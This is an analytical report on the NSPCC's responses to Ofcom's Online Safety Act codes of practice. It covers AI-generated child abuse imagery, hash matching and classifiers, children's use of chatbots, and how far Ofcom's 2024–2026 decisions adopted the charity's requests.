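# The NSPCC's responses to Ofcom's Online Safety Act codes on generative AI risks

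## What are Ofcom's codes, and why did the NSPCC respond to them?

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes online services responsible for reducing the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act and writes codes of practice that set out how services can comply. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British children's charity, responded to Ofcom's consultations on the codes in 2024 and 2025. Part of its responses concerned generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video from a prompt. Offenders were using such models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and children had begun to use chatbots. Much of the rest concerned whether the codes were strong enough to change what large platforms do.

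### What the Act requires

The Act covers user-to-user services, which are sites and apps where people can encounter what other users generate, upload or share, such as social media, forums and dating apps. It also covers search services, such as Google and Bing, which let people search more than one website or database. The Act applies only to services with links to the UK (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library). Whether it covers a particular AI chatbot depends on how the chatbot works.

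A provider must first assess the risk of illegal content and activity on its service. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risk from content that is legal but harmful to them, such as material promoting suicide or eating disorders. It must then put proportionate systems in place to reduce those risks, and give users a way to report content and complain. Since 7 April 2026, user-to-user services have also had to report the child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. That duty has not yet started for search services, according to the roadmap that Ofcom (2023) first published with the Act and last updated in July 2026.

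Ofcom can fine a provider that breaches these duties, or ask a court to have a service blocked. In September 2026 it fined the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for failing to use effective age checks to keep children out. The case is one of many in *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running log of the regime.

### Duties, codes and the "safe harbour"

The Act requires "proportionate" measures, but it doesn't specify whether a company needs software to scan uploads, or which of its users need extra protection. Ofcom's codes provide this detail. Each code lists the measures Ofcom recommends and specifies which services each measure is meant for, mostly by size and level of risk. One such measure is hash matching, in which a service compares a file's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints of known illegal images.

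Providers must meet their legal duties, but they can choose whether to adopt the measures in the codes, which the online safety minister, Murray (2026), describes in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* as measures that providers "can take to meet those duties". A provider that takes a different approach must record what it did and how that meets the duty, and must have particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. Ofcom also allows for alternatives in its enforcement. Reed Smith reports that when Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services in October 2026, one of its questions was whether they had used hash matching "or any alternative" to stop people sharing intimate images without consent.

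Public announcements tend to blur the difference between what the law requires and what Ofcom recommends. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the press release on the newest measures from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), describes "new laws" forcing pornography sites to use hash matching. But Murray's statement to Parliament on the same day says that Ofcom recommends it.

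Although the codes only recommend measures, section 49 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives providers a legal reason to adopt them. If a provider uses the measures that a code recommends for a duty, and that are relevant to its service, Ofcom must treat it as complying with that duty. In *Our approach to developing Codes measures* (2024), the chapter explaining its first codes, Ofcom calls this a "safe harbour" and recognises that some providers would rather use the recommended measures than take any risk by trying alternatives.

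The choice of measures in a code therefore matters a great deal. Under section 41, following a code can satisfy a company's duty to reduce risk, but not its duty to assess it. A company could honestly assess its risks and find a serious one that no measure in the code addresses. If it applied every measure relevant to it, it would still meet its duty to reduce risk, even if that serious risk remained unchanged.

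This happened with livestreaming, as the Online Safety Act Network, which brings together civil society organisations working on the Act, pointed out in *Ofcom's protection of children consultation* (2024). Ofcom had identified livestreaming as a source of several harms to children in its draft Register of Risks, its assessment of how each harm arises online, but its draft codes for children contained no measure on it. Ofcom proposed livestreaming measures in June 2025, about a year later. The network made the same complaint about generative AI.

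As a remedy, the network proposed a single general measure requiring every service to respond to the risks in its own assessment, for instance by redesigning a feature, limiting access to it or, if the harm was severe enough, withdrawing it. Ofcom refused, saying that Parliament had created the safe harbour and that Ofcom had no discretion over it. It added that the Act calls only for proportionate steps, and that a measure must be clear enough for a provider to know what compliance involves. Ofcom said it also needed to know this to assess a measure's impact. Instead, it strengthened the governance measures so that a company following the codes has formal processes to account for risks that remain after it has applied the codes.

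Ofcom is right about the safe harbour, since it has no choice under section 49. Its argument from clarity is less convincing. In the same chapter, Ofcom describes some of its measures, such as tracking new kinds of illegal harm, as "general" and says they give providers considerable flexibility, though it maintains that they still make clear what a provider must do. A company can also keep very good records of a remaining risk without reducing it.

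Charities also feared that if following the codes is enough for compliance, companies would have less reason to go beyond them and might even drop protections they already have. Ofcom lists the NSPCC among those who raised this in the consultation on illegal content. Ofcom's draft guidance on children's risk assessments partly addressed this concern by warning that a service may raise its risk level if it stops using an existing protection. That warning should discourage services from dropping protections, but as the network observed, it gives them no reason to improve.

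### How Ofcom makes a code

To write its codes, Ofcom first gathers evidence of harm in its Register of Risks, which services also use to assess their own risks. It then drafts measures, estimates their costs and effects, and consults on them. Under section 41 of the Act, Ofcom must consult, among others, the Secretary of State, industry representatives, the Children's Commissioner and experts in emerging technology. It must also consult people who appear to it to represent children's interests, and a national children's charity such as the NSPCC is an obvious candidate.

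Respondents can ask Ofcom to change the Register or the codes. If Ofcom adds a risk to the Register, services have better reason to look for it, but they have nothing specific to do about it until a code contains a measure. According to Ofcom, the NSPCC was one of several respondents to the children's consultation that questioned the link between the Register and the codes and asked why some risks had no matching measure.

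Responding to Ofcom's consultations takes a lot of work. The network said the illegal content consultation ran to more than 1,900 pages and the children's one to more than 1,300. Few parents and hardly any children will read that much, so organisations with policy staff do much of the arguing on their behalf.

After the consultation, Ofcom publishes a statement with its final measures and its reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions. Ofcom submits the code to the Secretary of State, who can direct changes only on limited grounds, such as national security or public safety, and otherwise lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it, not counting longer recesses. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code and it takes effect 21 days later. Amendments follow the same route unless they are minor.

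Parliament gave Ofcom 18 months from the passing of the Act to submit the first codes, and the safety duties could not take effect before the codes did. Ofcom therefore decided to confirm most of its original proposals quickly and add to them later. It admitted that it was hard to produce the most far-reaching codes quickly. Much of the disagreement between Ofcom and the charities stems from this decision.

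### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance* and its roadmap. The closing dates of the first two consultations come from the Online Safety Act Network, and the dates when the 2026 amendments took effect come from Reed Smith.

| Measures | Consultation | Ofcom's decision | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content codes | November 2023 to February 2024 | 16 December 2024 | 17 March 2025 |
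| Children's codes | May 2024 to 17 July 2024 | 24 April 2025 | 25 July 2025 |
| Additional measures: hash matching for intimate images | 30 June to 20 October 2025 | 18 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Additional measures: crisis response | 30 June to 20 October 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Additional measures: the main package | 30 June to 20 October 2025 | 16 November 2026 | Not yet |

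Services had to complete assessments before each of the first two sets of codes took effect. Their first illegal content risk assessments were due by 16 March 2025. They had until 16 April to determine whether children were likely to use their service and, if so, until 24 July to complete a children's risk assessment.

The additional measures came out of one consultation, but Ofcom decided two parts early because it considered them urgent. The main package followed on 16 November 2026. It consists of one new code on proactive technology and amendments to four existing codes, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Ofcom now recommends, among other things, that relevant services look for previously unidentified abuse images and ban users who share such material.

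None of this is in force yet. The government laid the package before Parliament on the day of the decision. Without allowing for a Christmas recess, the 40 days from then end on 25 December, and a further 21 days mean the measures cannot take effect before the middle of January 2027. The illegal content codes and the children's codes each took effect about three months after publication, which would suggest February. Ofcom plans to consult again in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

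### What the NSPCC brings to a consultation

The NSPCC has material that most respondents lack, because it runs helplines. Childline, which opened in 1986, offers children free and confidential counselling at any hour, by phone and online. It has delivered over six million sessions, by the NSPCC's count. A separate NSPCC Helpline takes calls from parents, professionals and other adults, and the charity uses data from both in its briefings on the problems that children face. NSPCC's *Consultation response form* (2024), its answer to the children's consultation, cites contacts to Childline, consultation with children and the charity's own review of the research to show which features do the most harm. These include algorithmic recommendations, messaging and unwanted connections.

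The charity also uses police figures. UK police recorded 6,350 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2022/23, an increase of 82% since the offence came into force in 2017/18. Snapchat was involved in 26% of online grooming offences and platforms owned by Meta in 47%. These figures help show which companies a code must reach to make a difference. They exclude unreported offences, and a rise may reflect better reporting as well as more abuse.

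Young people also contribute directly. The NSPCC's Voice of Online Youth is a group of 13- to 17-year-olds from across the UK, according to NWG Network, and Quinn says the charity's report on generative AI drew on a panel aged 13 to 16. Such panels can help show how a product looks to teenagers, but they can't be used to estimate how many teenagers it has harmed.

NSPCC documents include Childline "snapshots", which are short accounts in a child's voice. In one, a 12-year-old girl asks how accurate ChatGPT is, because it told her that she might have anxiety or depression and she has started to think so herself. The NSPCC says that snapshots are based on real Childline users but are not necessarily direct quotes, and that it changes names and other potentially identifying details. Their exact wording is therefore not reliable evidence of what a child said. Snapshots also do not confirm that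 what a child reports is true. In a briefing on suicidal thoughts, the NSPCC (2026) cautions that it has not assessed children's mental health, and that any condition it mentions is one that a caller described.

Snapshots also cannot measure how common a problem is, because only children who know of Childline and decide to ask for help contact it, and the NSPCC chooses which accounts to print. Even the total number of contacts is a poor guide, since it depends on what Childline can handle as well as on what children need. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Childline provided over 250,000 counselling sessions in the last full year before the pandemic and has since provided around 90,000 fewer. Childline attributed part of the fall to moving resources to web chat and email, and said that demand had certainly not decreased.

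A snapshot is reasonable evidence that something happens to children, and often of how it happens. That is useful for the Register of Risks, where Ofcom describes how harm arises. It is harder to get a new measure added to a code with a snapshot, because Ofcom has to be satisfied that the measure is proportionate. To judge that, Ofcom needs some idea of how large the harm is and whether the measure would reduce it.

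## What did the NSPCC say about AI-generated abuse material, and did the codes change?

AI-generated CSAM took up very little of the NSPCC's response to the draft illegal content codes in February 2024. Ofcom had asked 54 questions, and the charity raised the subject in three of its answers, for five paragraphs in all. Private messaging and grooming got far more room, and even virtual reality got slightly more. The NSPCC didn't mention chatbots. (It kept one passage about the draft codes confidential, so this describes the published text.)

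### AI in the February 2024 response

The longest passage is in the answer to Question 2, on how different features of a service lead to different illegal harms. The NSPCC broadly agreed with Ofcom's analysis of CSAM, but pointed out that the draft review of how these offences appear online omitted AI-generated material. It cited evidence from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. IWF analysts were already removing AI images in Category A, the most serious category, and had found online manuals for making them.

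The NSPCC then warned that such images normalise the sexual abuse of children, though it cited no research on that effect. It also said that offenders often start from pictures of real children, who become victims, or victims again, each time someone generates or views an image. It expected that as the images spread and become more realistic, the police will find it harder to identify children who need urgent protection, presumably because officers must first work out whether the child in a picture exists. Finally, it said that people can copy and alter the images on a scale that makes them hard for platforms to detect and moderate.

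Only the last of these points leads directly to a measure that Ofcom could put in a code. The NSPCC returned to that point in its answer on automated moderation, where it called the lack of any measure for detecting new CSAM a major gap. It argued that generative AI made the gap more serious because, without such detection, large numbers of synthetic images could overwhelm moderators.

Ofcom's draft guidance on judging whether content is illegal had already recognised the threat of AI-generated CSAM, and had noted that discussing how to make it, or linking to tools that directly help to produce it, could also be illegal. In the remaining mention, the NSPCC welcomed this and asked Ofcom to keep monitoring the problem. Its complaint in Question 2 was therefore only about an omission from one document.

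The NSPCC asked for nothing from the companies that build image generators. It connected only one of its proposals for a code to AI, the detection of new abuse material, and its reasons for wanting this would have applied without AI. The response also includes a 16-year-old boy's report to Childline that someone had made fake sexual pictures of him and demanded £200. The NSPCC used this as evidence about fake profiles and didn't say how the person had made the pictures.

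### Why hash matching misses a new image

Ofcom's main automated measure against CSAM in the draft codes was hash matching, which the NSPCC strongly supported. The method depends on a database of known images, so it only detects images that somebody has already found.

Suppose someone generates an abuse image on a Monday and posts it on a forum. The forum's software computes the image's fingerprint and looks for it in the database. Nobody has catalogued the image, so the software finds no match and the post goes up. On Thursday a user reports it, a moderator confirms that it is illegal, and the organisation that runs the database adds the fingerprint. Any service that uses the database can then block a copy and, as DCMS notes, nobody has to see it first.

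Hash matching therefore works on AI-generated images once they are on the list. It misses new images, whether they are synthetic or photographs of real abuse. AI increases the supply of new images, because an offender with a generator can produce them much faster than analysts can find and list them.

To catch the image on Monday, the forum would need a classifier, which is software trained to detect likely abuse from a picture's content. The NSPCC cited one built by Google, which Meta used alongside its own on the parts of Facebook and Instagram without end-to-end encryption. Its other examples were one the IWF had worked on with the company SafeToNet and one that drew on the UK's Child Abuse Image Database.

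The NSPCC's evidence on accuracy was weaker for classifiers than for hash matching. It cited an estimate that Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, wrongly flags fewer than one image in a trillion, but gave no comparable figure for classifiers. At PhotoDNA's estimated rate, a service handling a billion images a day would average at most one false alarm in nearly three years. If a classifier wrongly flagged one image in every 100,000, the same service would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

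The NSPCC responded that trained people should check what the software flags, as they do at Google. It argued that leaving a child in an abusive situation does more harm than a mistaken flag that a moderator investigates and drops. That is a reasonable way to weigh the two errors, but it relies on having enough moderators to review the flagged material, even if a classifier sorts it first. The NSPCC was also warning that AI-generated images could overwhelm those moderators.

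The charity also tried to show how much unseen material there is, reporting that services using Google's tool had classified over six billion images in six months of 2021. That figure appears to count the images the tool examined rather than the abuse it found, so it is weak evidence of the size of the problem. The NSPCC conceded that nobody could know the true scale until many more services used such tools.

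### The wider case that the codes were too weak

Most of the NSPCC's criticism was about how Ofcom chose its measures and which services they applied to, and little of it was about AI. The charity supported the draft codes as a minimum standard, but thought many of the platforms that worried it most would already comply and that children might not benefit until the next version. It noted that large services already widely used several of the proposed measures, including hash matching and tools for reporting and blocking.

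This point is strong for AI-generated images, because a large platform that already checked uploads against a database could follow the draft measures on detecting CSAM without doing anything new about images that weren't in the database.

The NSPCC blamed Ofcom's standard of evidence, saying that Ofcom was recommending only measures already widespread in the industry, which favoured the industry's interests. This is a particular problem when a harm changes quickly. Ofcom can begin consulting on a defence only after companies have built it and enough of them have adopted it to show that it works, and by then offenders may have better AI generators.

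Ofcom has good reason to want evidence, though, because a poor classifier recommended to every large platform could lead to many wrongful accusations. The most practical suggestion in the NSPCC's response was that Ofcom use its legal powers to demand information from companies, including on tools for finding unknown CSAM, before writing the next code. Ofcom could then judge a new tool on performance data from the few companies that used it, without waiting for the rest to adopt it.

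The charity also suggested that Ofcom should sometimes set a result for services to achieve, such as reducing the number of fake profiles, and let them decide how. Such a target could suit AI-generated images because it would not go out of date as the technology changes. But Ofcom would need to measure the result. If nobody knows how much undetected material a platform carries, a fall in removals could mean either that there is less material or that the platform is missing more of it.

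The NSPCC feared that companies would do no more than the codes specified. This concern applies directly to AI-generated images, because a company could use only hash matching and never pay for a classifier. But this was a prediction, and the NSPCC had no example of a company dropping a classifier because of the draft codes. Google and Meta had adopted classifiers before any code specified them.

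The NSPCC argued that Ofcom's definition of a large service, one with more than seven million monthly UK users (about 10% of the population), could miss services popular with children. The UK has just over 14 million children, so a service used by 10% of them would have 1.4 million child users and could fall far below the threshold. The NSPCC named Kik and Yubo as likely examples, but acknowledged that data on user numbers was limited. Police had recorded Kik in more than 450 grooming cases between 2017/18 and 2022/23. The charity wanted a new category of "large services for children", and wanted Ofcom to start by applying key measures to risky services with over 700,000 users.

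This is a good argument about grooming, because offenders go where children are. It matters less for AI-generated images, which adults can exchange on services that few children use. The draft measure on hash matching already covered services with 700,000 users if their risk of CSAM was high, and the NSPCC wanted to add those with a medium risk. In the charity's police data, Snapchat appeared in 43% of child abuse image offences and Meta's platforms in 33%, and these were large services under any definition.

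Ofcom had proposed that some services track evidence of new and increasing kinds of illegal harm. The NSPCC wanted small services with specific or multiple risks to do this too, because they could not adapt to threats they didn't know about. The NSPCC didn't connect this request to AI, but a small image-sharing site that followed it would have had a reason to look for AI-generated CSAM before Ofcom recommended any tool for finding it.

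### The codes of December 2024

The first illegal content codes, published on 16 December 2024, kept hash matching for known CSAM. They covered an AI-generated image once its fingerprint was in a database, but Ofcom had still not recommended that services look for new images, which was among the measures it left for later.

In *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*, Ray-Hill (2024), then the IWF's interim chief executive, approved of the measure on known imagery but called for more ambition and more action to stop people sharing CSAM in private communications. The NSPCC had made a similar point in February, citing official statistics that 74% of online approaches to children by someone they don't know begin in private messages.

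The first codes had some effect even without detection of new images. Ofcom later reported that file-sharing services, which offenders often use to distribute CSAM at scale, had adopted automated tools against it after an enforcement programme. These services had evidently not been doing everything in the codes already, so measures that are routine for a large company can change what others do. This doesn't refute the NSPCC's complaint, which was mainly about the largest social media platforms.

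### From the 2025 proposals to the decision of November 2026

Ofcom addressed unseen CSAM again in its consultation on additional measures, which opened on 30 June 2025. It also proposed that services ban users who share child sexual exploitation and abuse material. Quinn describes other proposals that would have stopped viewers from commenting on, sending gifts to or recording children's livestreams. The NSPCC had asked for measures on unseen CSAM, user bans and livestreaming in February 2024.

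The decision took more than a year longer. In its December 2025 bulletin, Ofcom (2025) still made detecting new CSAM subject to the outcome of the consultation, and limited it to technologies that were "accurate and effective".

Ofcom decided on 16 November 2026 to recommend the measure. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that it applies only to content that users share publicly on large platforms, and that it would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves the package. That would be three years after the NSPCC asked for it.

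The table compares the charity's main requests on CSAM and livestreaming with the outcome, as Martin and Murray describe it.

| The NSPCC's request in February 2024 | Ofcom's decision in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large services and risky ones should detect new CSAM as well as known CSAM | Large platforms should detect new CSAM, in publicly shared content only |
| More services should use hash matching, starting with medium-risk ones that have 700,000 users | Pornography services that host users' content should use it |
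| Ofcom should develop criteria for blocking people who share CSAM, with more leniency for children | Services should permanently ban adults who share it or groom children, with some exceptions |
| Services should look for suspicious patterns, including in the unencrypted details of encrypted groups | Services may judge a whole encrypted group by its picture, its description or certain coded terms |
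| A future code should tackle abuse on livestreams | Ofcom will not limit comments, gifts or recording for now, because of the planned social media ban for under-16s |

The bans apply to all services that host user content, whatever their size. The exceptions to the bans resemble what the NSPCC had suggested. It had said that some adults share an abuse image out of shock or to get it taken down, and that services might let them appeal. Ofcom allows exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. Ofcom treats AI-generated content that users share like any other user content, so the bans should also cover people who share synthetic CSAM.

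By this time, AI was part of the public case for stronger measures. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*, AI-enabled growth in CSAM forced Ofcom to act. The measure doesn't depend on how an image was made, so it should help with new photographs of abuse as well as synthetic images.

The NSPCC had wanted Ofcom to rethink how much evidence a measure needs. Ofcom accepted the charity's proposal on detection but kept its existing standard of evidence. In the same decision, it dropped a plan for platforms to detect fraud automatically, saying that it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for CSAM images. Measures against a new harm with less proven tools would also have to wait until the tools met that standard.

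The NSPCC's influence on the result is also hard to judge, because other organisations wanted similar changes. In the government's press release, Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, said the IWF's evidence had helped shape the codes. She welcomed the measures on unknown CSAM and the wider use of hash matching, and said there was more work to do.

The largest remaining gap is in private messages, where services following the new code do not have to look for previously unseen images. Some campaigners wanted companies to scan pictures on users' phones before encryption, but Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices. Section 121 does let Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The NSPCC had asked in 2024 for guidance on how and when Ofcom would use this power. The accuracy standards for such software came into force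 only in September 2026, and Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool by the time of the November decision.

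## What did the NSPCC ask Ofcom to do about children's use of generative AI?

In Question 9 of its consultation on the draft children's codes, Ofcom asked whether respondents had identified risks to children from generative AI content or applications on user-to-user or search services. The NSPCC answered in July 2024 with four kinds of risk and a short list of requests. Ofcom had put the question under the heading "Evidence gathering for future work", so the answers were more likely to affect a later version of the codes than the first.

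The NSPCC's general view was that AI mostly made familiar dangers worse. Children who raised AI with Childline also talked about social media.

### The evidence for the four risks

On faked sexual images, the NSPCC repeated much of what it had said in February about offenders and the police, and added that children were making such images too. It said some victims were afraid to tell anyone in case adults thought the pictures were real. A 15-year-old girl told Childline that a stranger had made nude pictures with her face and her room in the background. She thought the stranger had edited photos from her Instagram account, and she doubted her parents would believe her.

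The NSPCC reused its February account of the 16-year-old boy and the £200 demand, this time as proof that people were already using AI to extort children. Neither the boy nor the girl mentioned AI. AI may well have been involved in both cases, but someone with ordinary photo-editing software could have made the pictures. The NSPCC also warned that offenders might in future move from AI images to abusing children offline.

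The section on grooming consisted almost entirely of forecasts. The National Crime Agency had warned that it expected some offenders to use AI to groom children at scale through automated conversations. The NSPCC added that fraudsters were already imitating faces and voices in real time for romance scams, and that abusers might do the same. It had no Childline account of this. The agency's forecast is plausible because a groomer has limited time to write messages, and a chatbot would remove that limit.

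The NSPCC had better evidence on bullying, which it included under a different question, on recommender systems. A 14-year-old boy told Childline that boys at his school had "used deepfake" to make a video of him saying he was gay, along with fake screenshots of chats. He wanted to tell a teacher but thought it would be his word against theirs. His account is clearer than the two about sexual images because he named the technology himself.

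The last risk was false information, for which the NSPCC relied on the case of the 12-year-old girl whom ChatGPT had told she might have anxiety or depression. Her case is the main reason the response mentions chatbots. The NSPCC presented it as an example of "hallucination", where a model confidently gives a plausible but incorrect answer. But the account doesn't show that the answer was incorrect, because it includes neither what she typed nor any assessment of her health. Still, she took a chatbot's suggestion about her mental health seriously enough to contact a helpline, which would be a concern even if the suggestion had been right.

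The NSPCC also consulted 38 children and young people aged 10 to 17 for its response, but none of the views it reported from them were about generative AI. The response did not discuss children treating a chatbot as a friend or therapist, a behaviour The Independent described in a March 2025 interview with the charity's new chief executive, Chris Sherwood.

The same interview included a figure missing from the July response. Childline had recorded 178 counselling sessions in the previous year that mentioned AI-related phrases, according to Magzter's copy of the article, *AI abuse 'a bigger danger to children than social media'*. The main concerns included mental health, bullying, sexual abuse and problems at school. Based on the New Statesman's figures, Childline now provides roughly 160,000 sessions a year, which would make this about one session in 900. The count includes children who mentioned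 AI only in passing and leaves out those who described a faked picture without mentioning AI, as the 15-year-old and 16-year-old had done.

### What the NSPCC asked for

The NSPCC made four main requests in its answer to Question 9. It wanted Ofcom to make services thoroughly consider the risks to children if those services offered access to AI applications, built AI into their products or let users share AI-made content. Most social media platforms do at least the last of these.

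The NSPCC wanted users to be able to report harmful AI content on every service. For this it cited a draft measure, SD1, which appears to have covered only the reporting of suggestions that a search engine offers as people type.

The NSPCC also wanted Ofcom to require services to track how much of their content was AI-made, monitor users' reports about that content and find out how AI was affecting safety. Finally, it asked Ofcom to publish a report on the risks of generative AI, what platforms were doing about them and the gaps in Ofcom's powers.

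All of these are ways of finding out about a problem, and none would have changed how a chatbot answered a child. The NSPCC's requests about search came closer to doing that. It wanted services to check AI-generated results for harmful content before children saw them, label AI-generated content, and warn clearly that it might be wrong. It also said search companies should add AI only if they could still apply Ofcom's draft safety measures. It considered this technically feasible but gave no technical evidence.

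The NSPCC accepted that the Act covered the harms the charity had listed, and said that regulated services therefore had a duty to reduce them. The Act clearly covers abuse images, grooming and bullying. The ChatGPT case is less clear, because a doubtful suggestion that a girl has anxiety isn't obviously any of the kinds of content the Act names as harmful to children. Whether the Act applies to the chatbot is a separate question.

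### Can a platform count its AI-made content?

A platform that supplies the generator can easily track its output by recording each image or piece of text the tool produces. Material that users make elsewhere and upload is much harder to count. The platform can ask users to declare it, look for a marker the generator left in the file, or run software that estimates whether a model made it. But people who want to deceive others won't declare it, and a screenshot can remove some markers.

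Detection software also makes mistakes, which can badly distort the count. Suppose users upload a million images, of which 50,000 are AI-made. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 45,000 AI-made images and 47,500 that are not. The platform would report that about 9% of its images were AI-made, when the true figure was 5%. It could correct the total if it knew the detector's error rates, but those change as new generators appear.

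The NSPCC said that AI-made abuse images could be indistinguishable from real ones. Users' reports won't solve this, because some children find it hard to tell AI-made content from human work, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom report highlights growing AI use among UK children online* describes. Platforms would also need to define AI-made content, which might include a photograph with an AI-generated background or a message that a child wrote with an AI writing tool.

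Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of harm, because most AI-made pictures are harmless and a single faked nude can devastate a child. It would be more useful for platforms to record whether AI seems to have been involved in the reports that moderators uphold, and to check a random sample of other content by hand. That would be cheaper and closer to the NSPCC's aim of spotting new trends early.

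### New harms and old evidence

The NSPCC also complained that Ofcom's way of gathering evidence made the regulator slow to recognise new harms. Ofcom had acknowledged that children often adopt technology early, but the NSPCC said the draft Register of Risks was "inherently backwards looking" and had very little analysis of what might come next. It wanted guidance on how services should identify emerging risks, and faster updates to the Register and the codes. It estimated that at least 18 months would pass between Ofcom starting work on the children's codes and publishing the final version.

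One of the NSPCC's examples, unrelated to AI, was "underground subliminals", recordings with hidden messages that supposedly influence the listener's subconscious. A 10-year-old girl told Childline that she was using them to try to become underweight. The NSPCC became aware of the recordings in late 2023, but the children's codes did not take effect until July 2025.

The NSPCC made a related complaint about "non-designated content", meaning harmful content of a kind that the Act doesn't name. False health advice from a chatbot would probably have to fall into this category. Ofcom wanted evidence of a relationship between a specific kind of content and significant harm before it would recognise that kind. The NSPCC thought this too demanding, because research with children is slow and raises ethical problems. It wanted Ofcom to accept less formal evidence, draw on what it knew about similar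 harms, and ask whether harm was likely. It also read the Act as requiring services to deal with any such content they found in their own risk assessments, whether or not Ofcom had recognised it.

The argument is more convincing for the Register than for non-designated content. Services waste some time if the Register includes a risk that never materialises, but they may hide lawful and useful material from children if Ofcom is too quick to recognise a new kind of harmful content. The National Crime Agency's warning about automated grooming is a good candidate for the Register, provided Ofcom labels it as a forecast.

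When Ofcom asked whether respondents wanted to propose other kinds of non-designated content, the NSPCC had no suggestions, so it never tested whether AI misinformation could qualify. The final package covers the two kinds Ofcom had already proposed, body stigma and depression content, according to Reed Smith (2025).

### The final children's codes

Ofcom's *Protecting children from harms online* (2025), the statement published with the final codes on 24 April, describes age checks, safer recommendation algorithms, moderation, complaints procedures and support for children. Its overview mentions AI only once, in reference to a future consultation on using it to tackle illegal content. The table compares the NSPCC's requests on AI and emerging harms with the final package.

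| The NSPCC's request in July 2024 | The final package in April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Services should assess the risks of AI content and applications | Services must assess the risk of all content harmful to children, including kinds the Act does not name, but there is no separate assessment for AI | Partly adopted |
| Users should be able to report harmful AI content | Users can complain about any content harmful to children, which includes AI-made content | Adopted |
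| Services should track how much content is AI-made | No such measure | Not adopted |
| Ofcom should report on AI risks, platforms' responses and gaps in its powers | No such report | Not adopted |
| AI search should carry labels and warnings about false answers | Ofcom recorded this as a suggestion for an additional measure | Not adopted |
| The Register and guidance should deal better with emerging harms | The Register has more evidence on AI, and moderation policies should change as new risks emerge | Partly adopted |

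The two partial successes are modest. Ofcom added evidence on generative AI to the Register but acknowledged that gaps remained. The Act would have required services to assess harmful AI content that users shared even without the NSPCC's request.

Ofcom's *Volume 5 annexes* lists the additional measures that respondents suggested and explains Ofcom's general approach to them. Other respondents besides the NSPCC raised AI. Microsoft suggested classifiers and citations for AI search, and the American charity Common Sense Media wanted a dedicated channel for reporting AI content used in bullying. Ofcom had not assessed new measures that had no direct connection to its draft. It said it would consider them in future work, because adding any of them would have required another consultation and delayed the first codes.

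This is a fair reason for leaving out a tracking measure, which would have been expensive and hard to define. It doesn't explain why there was no report on AI, because Ofcom can publish research without amending a code, and has since done so on AI search. The polling company YouGov interviewed 24 adults for Ofcom's *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025). Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* discusses the problems of AI search and possible safeguards. Both are narrower than what the NSPCC had in mind, and the interviews included no children.

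The NSPCC called the final codes a "pivotal moment" but said Ofcom must go further, according to ITV News' *Ofcom announces 'game changing' new rules to keep children safe online* (2025). The NSPCC's main objection was about private messaging. Rani Govender, its policy manager for child safety online, told the Morning Star that unmoderated harmful content there "can spread like wildfire", and that end-to-end encrypted services would remain a major risk to children. The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, was harsher, saying the codes put technology companies' business interests before children's safety.

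### From platform rules to product checks

By April 2025 the NSPCC was taking its concerns about AI to the government. It had begun to appeal to ministers as well as Ofcom in September 2024, when it signed 5Rights Foundation's *Childrens Coalition Joint Statement on the Childrens Safety Duties Code of Practice* (2024). The signatories wanted Ofcom to be bolder about the draft codes in general, and ministers to consider new legislation if it wasn't.

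In January 2025 the NSPCC published *Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round*, which drew on research by AWO, a legal and technology consultancy, as well as on Childline and a panel of 11 young people. The AWO study, *Generative AI and Child Safety* by Botton, Harrington and colleagues, distinguishes between children who see AI-made content, children who create it, children whose likeness others use in deepfakes and children whom offenders target with AI. One Childline account from the launch involves a child in the second group, a 14-year-old boy who hid his identity from a girl online by sending her a picture of his friend's face on an AI-generated body. She then put the face on a naked body and demanded £50.

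The report identified seven risks: grooming, sexual harassment, bullying, extortion, abuse material, harmful content, and harmful advertisements and recommendations. AWO had asked experts for hypothetical risks as well as evidenced ones, so the longer list doesn't mean the NSPCC had found three new harms since July.

The remedies had changed much more than the risks. The NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks*, which announced the report, listed solutions that included removing child sexual abuse material from training data and assessing a model's risks before release. The charity wanted the government to place a statutory duty of care on generative AI companies, and to slow its plans for AI until that duty was in place. It also called for more research and for children's needs to be central to decisions about AI.

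To show public support, the NSPCC published a Savanta poll of 3,356 UK adults, conducted online between 22 and 30 June 2024. It found that 89% had some level of concern that "this type of technology may be unsafe for children", a figure that combines mild unease with serious alarm. Asked to choose, 78% preferred safety checks on new generative AI products, even if these delayed their release, to a speedy release without checks. Checks were easy to support because the alternative was to have none. The question, as the NSPCC reported it, also did not specify who would do the checking or how long the delay might be. The poll is good evidence that people like the idea of checks, but not that they would support any particular scheme.

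Savanta finished its fieldwork before the consultation closed on 17 July, so the NSPCC was asking the public about checks on AI products at about the time it was asking Ofcom for rules on platforms. This suggests that the charity hadn't simply changed its mind. It had also told Ofcom that services should test new features before launch. Its proposals differed partly because Ofcom can only write codes for services that the Act regulates, whereas the government can propose a new law.

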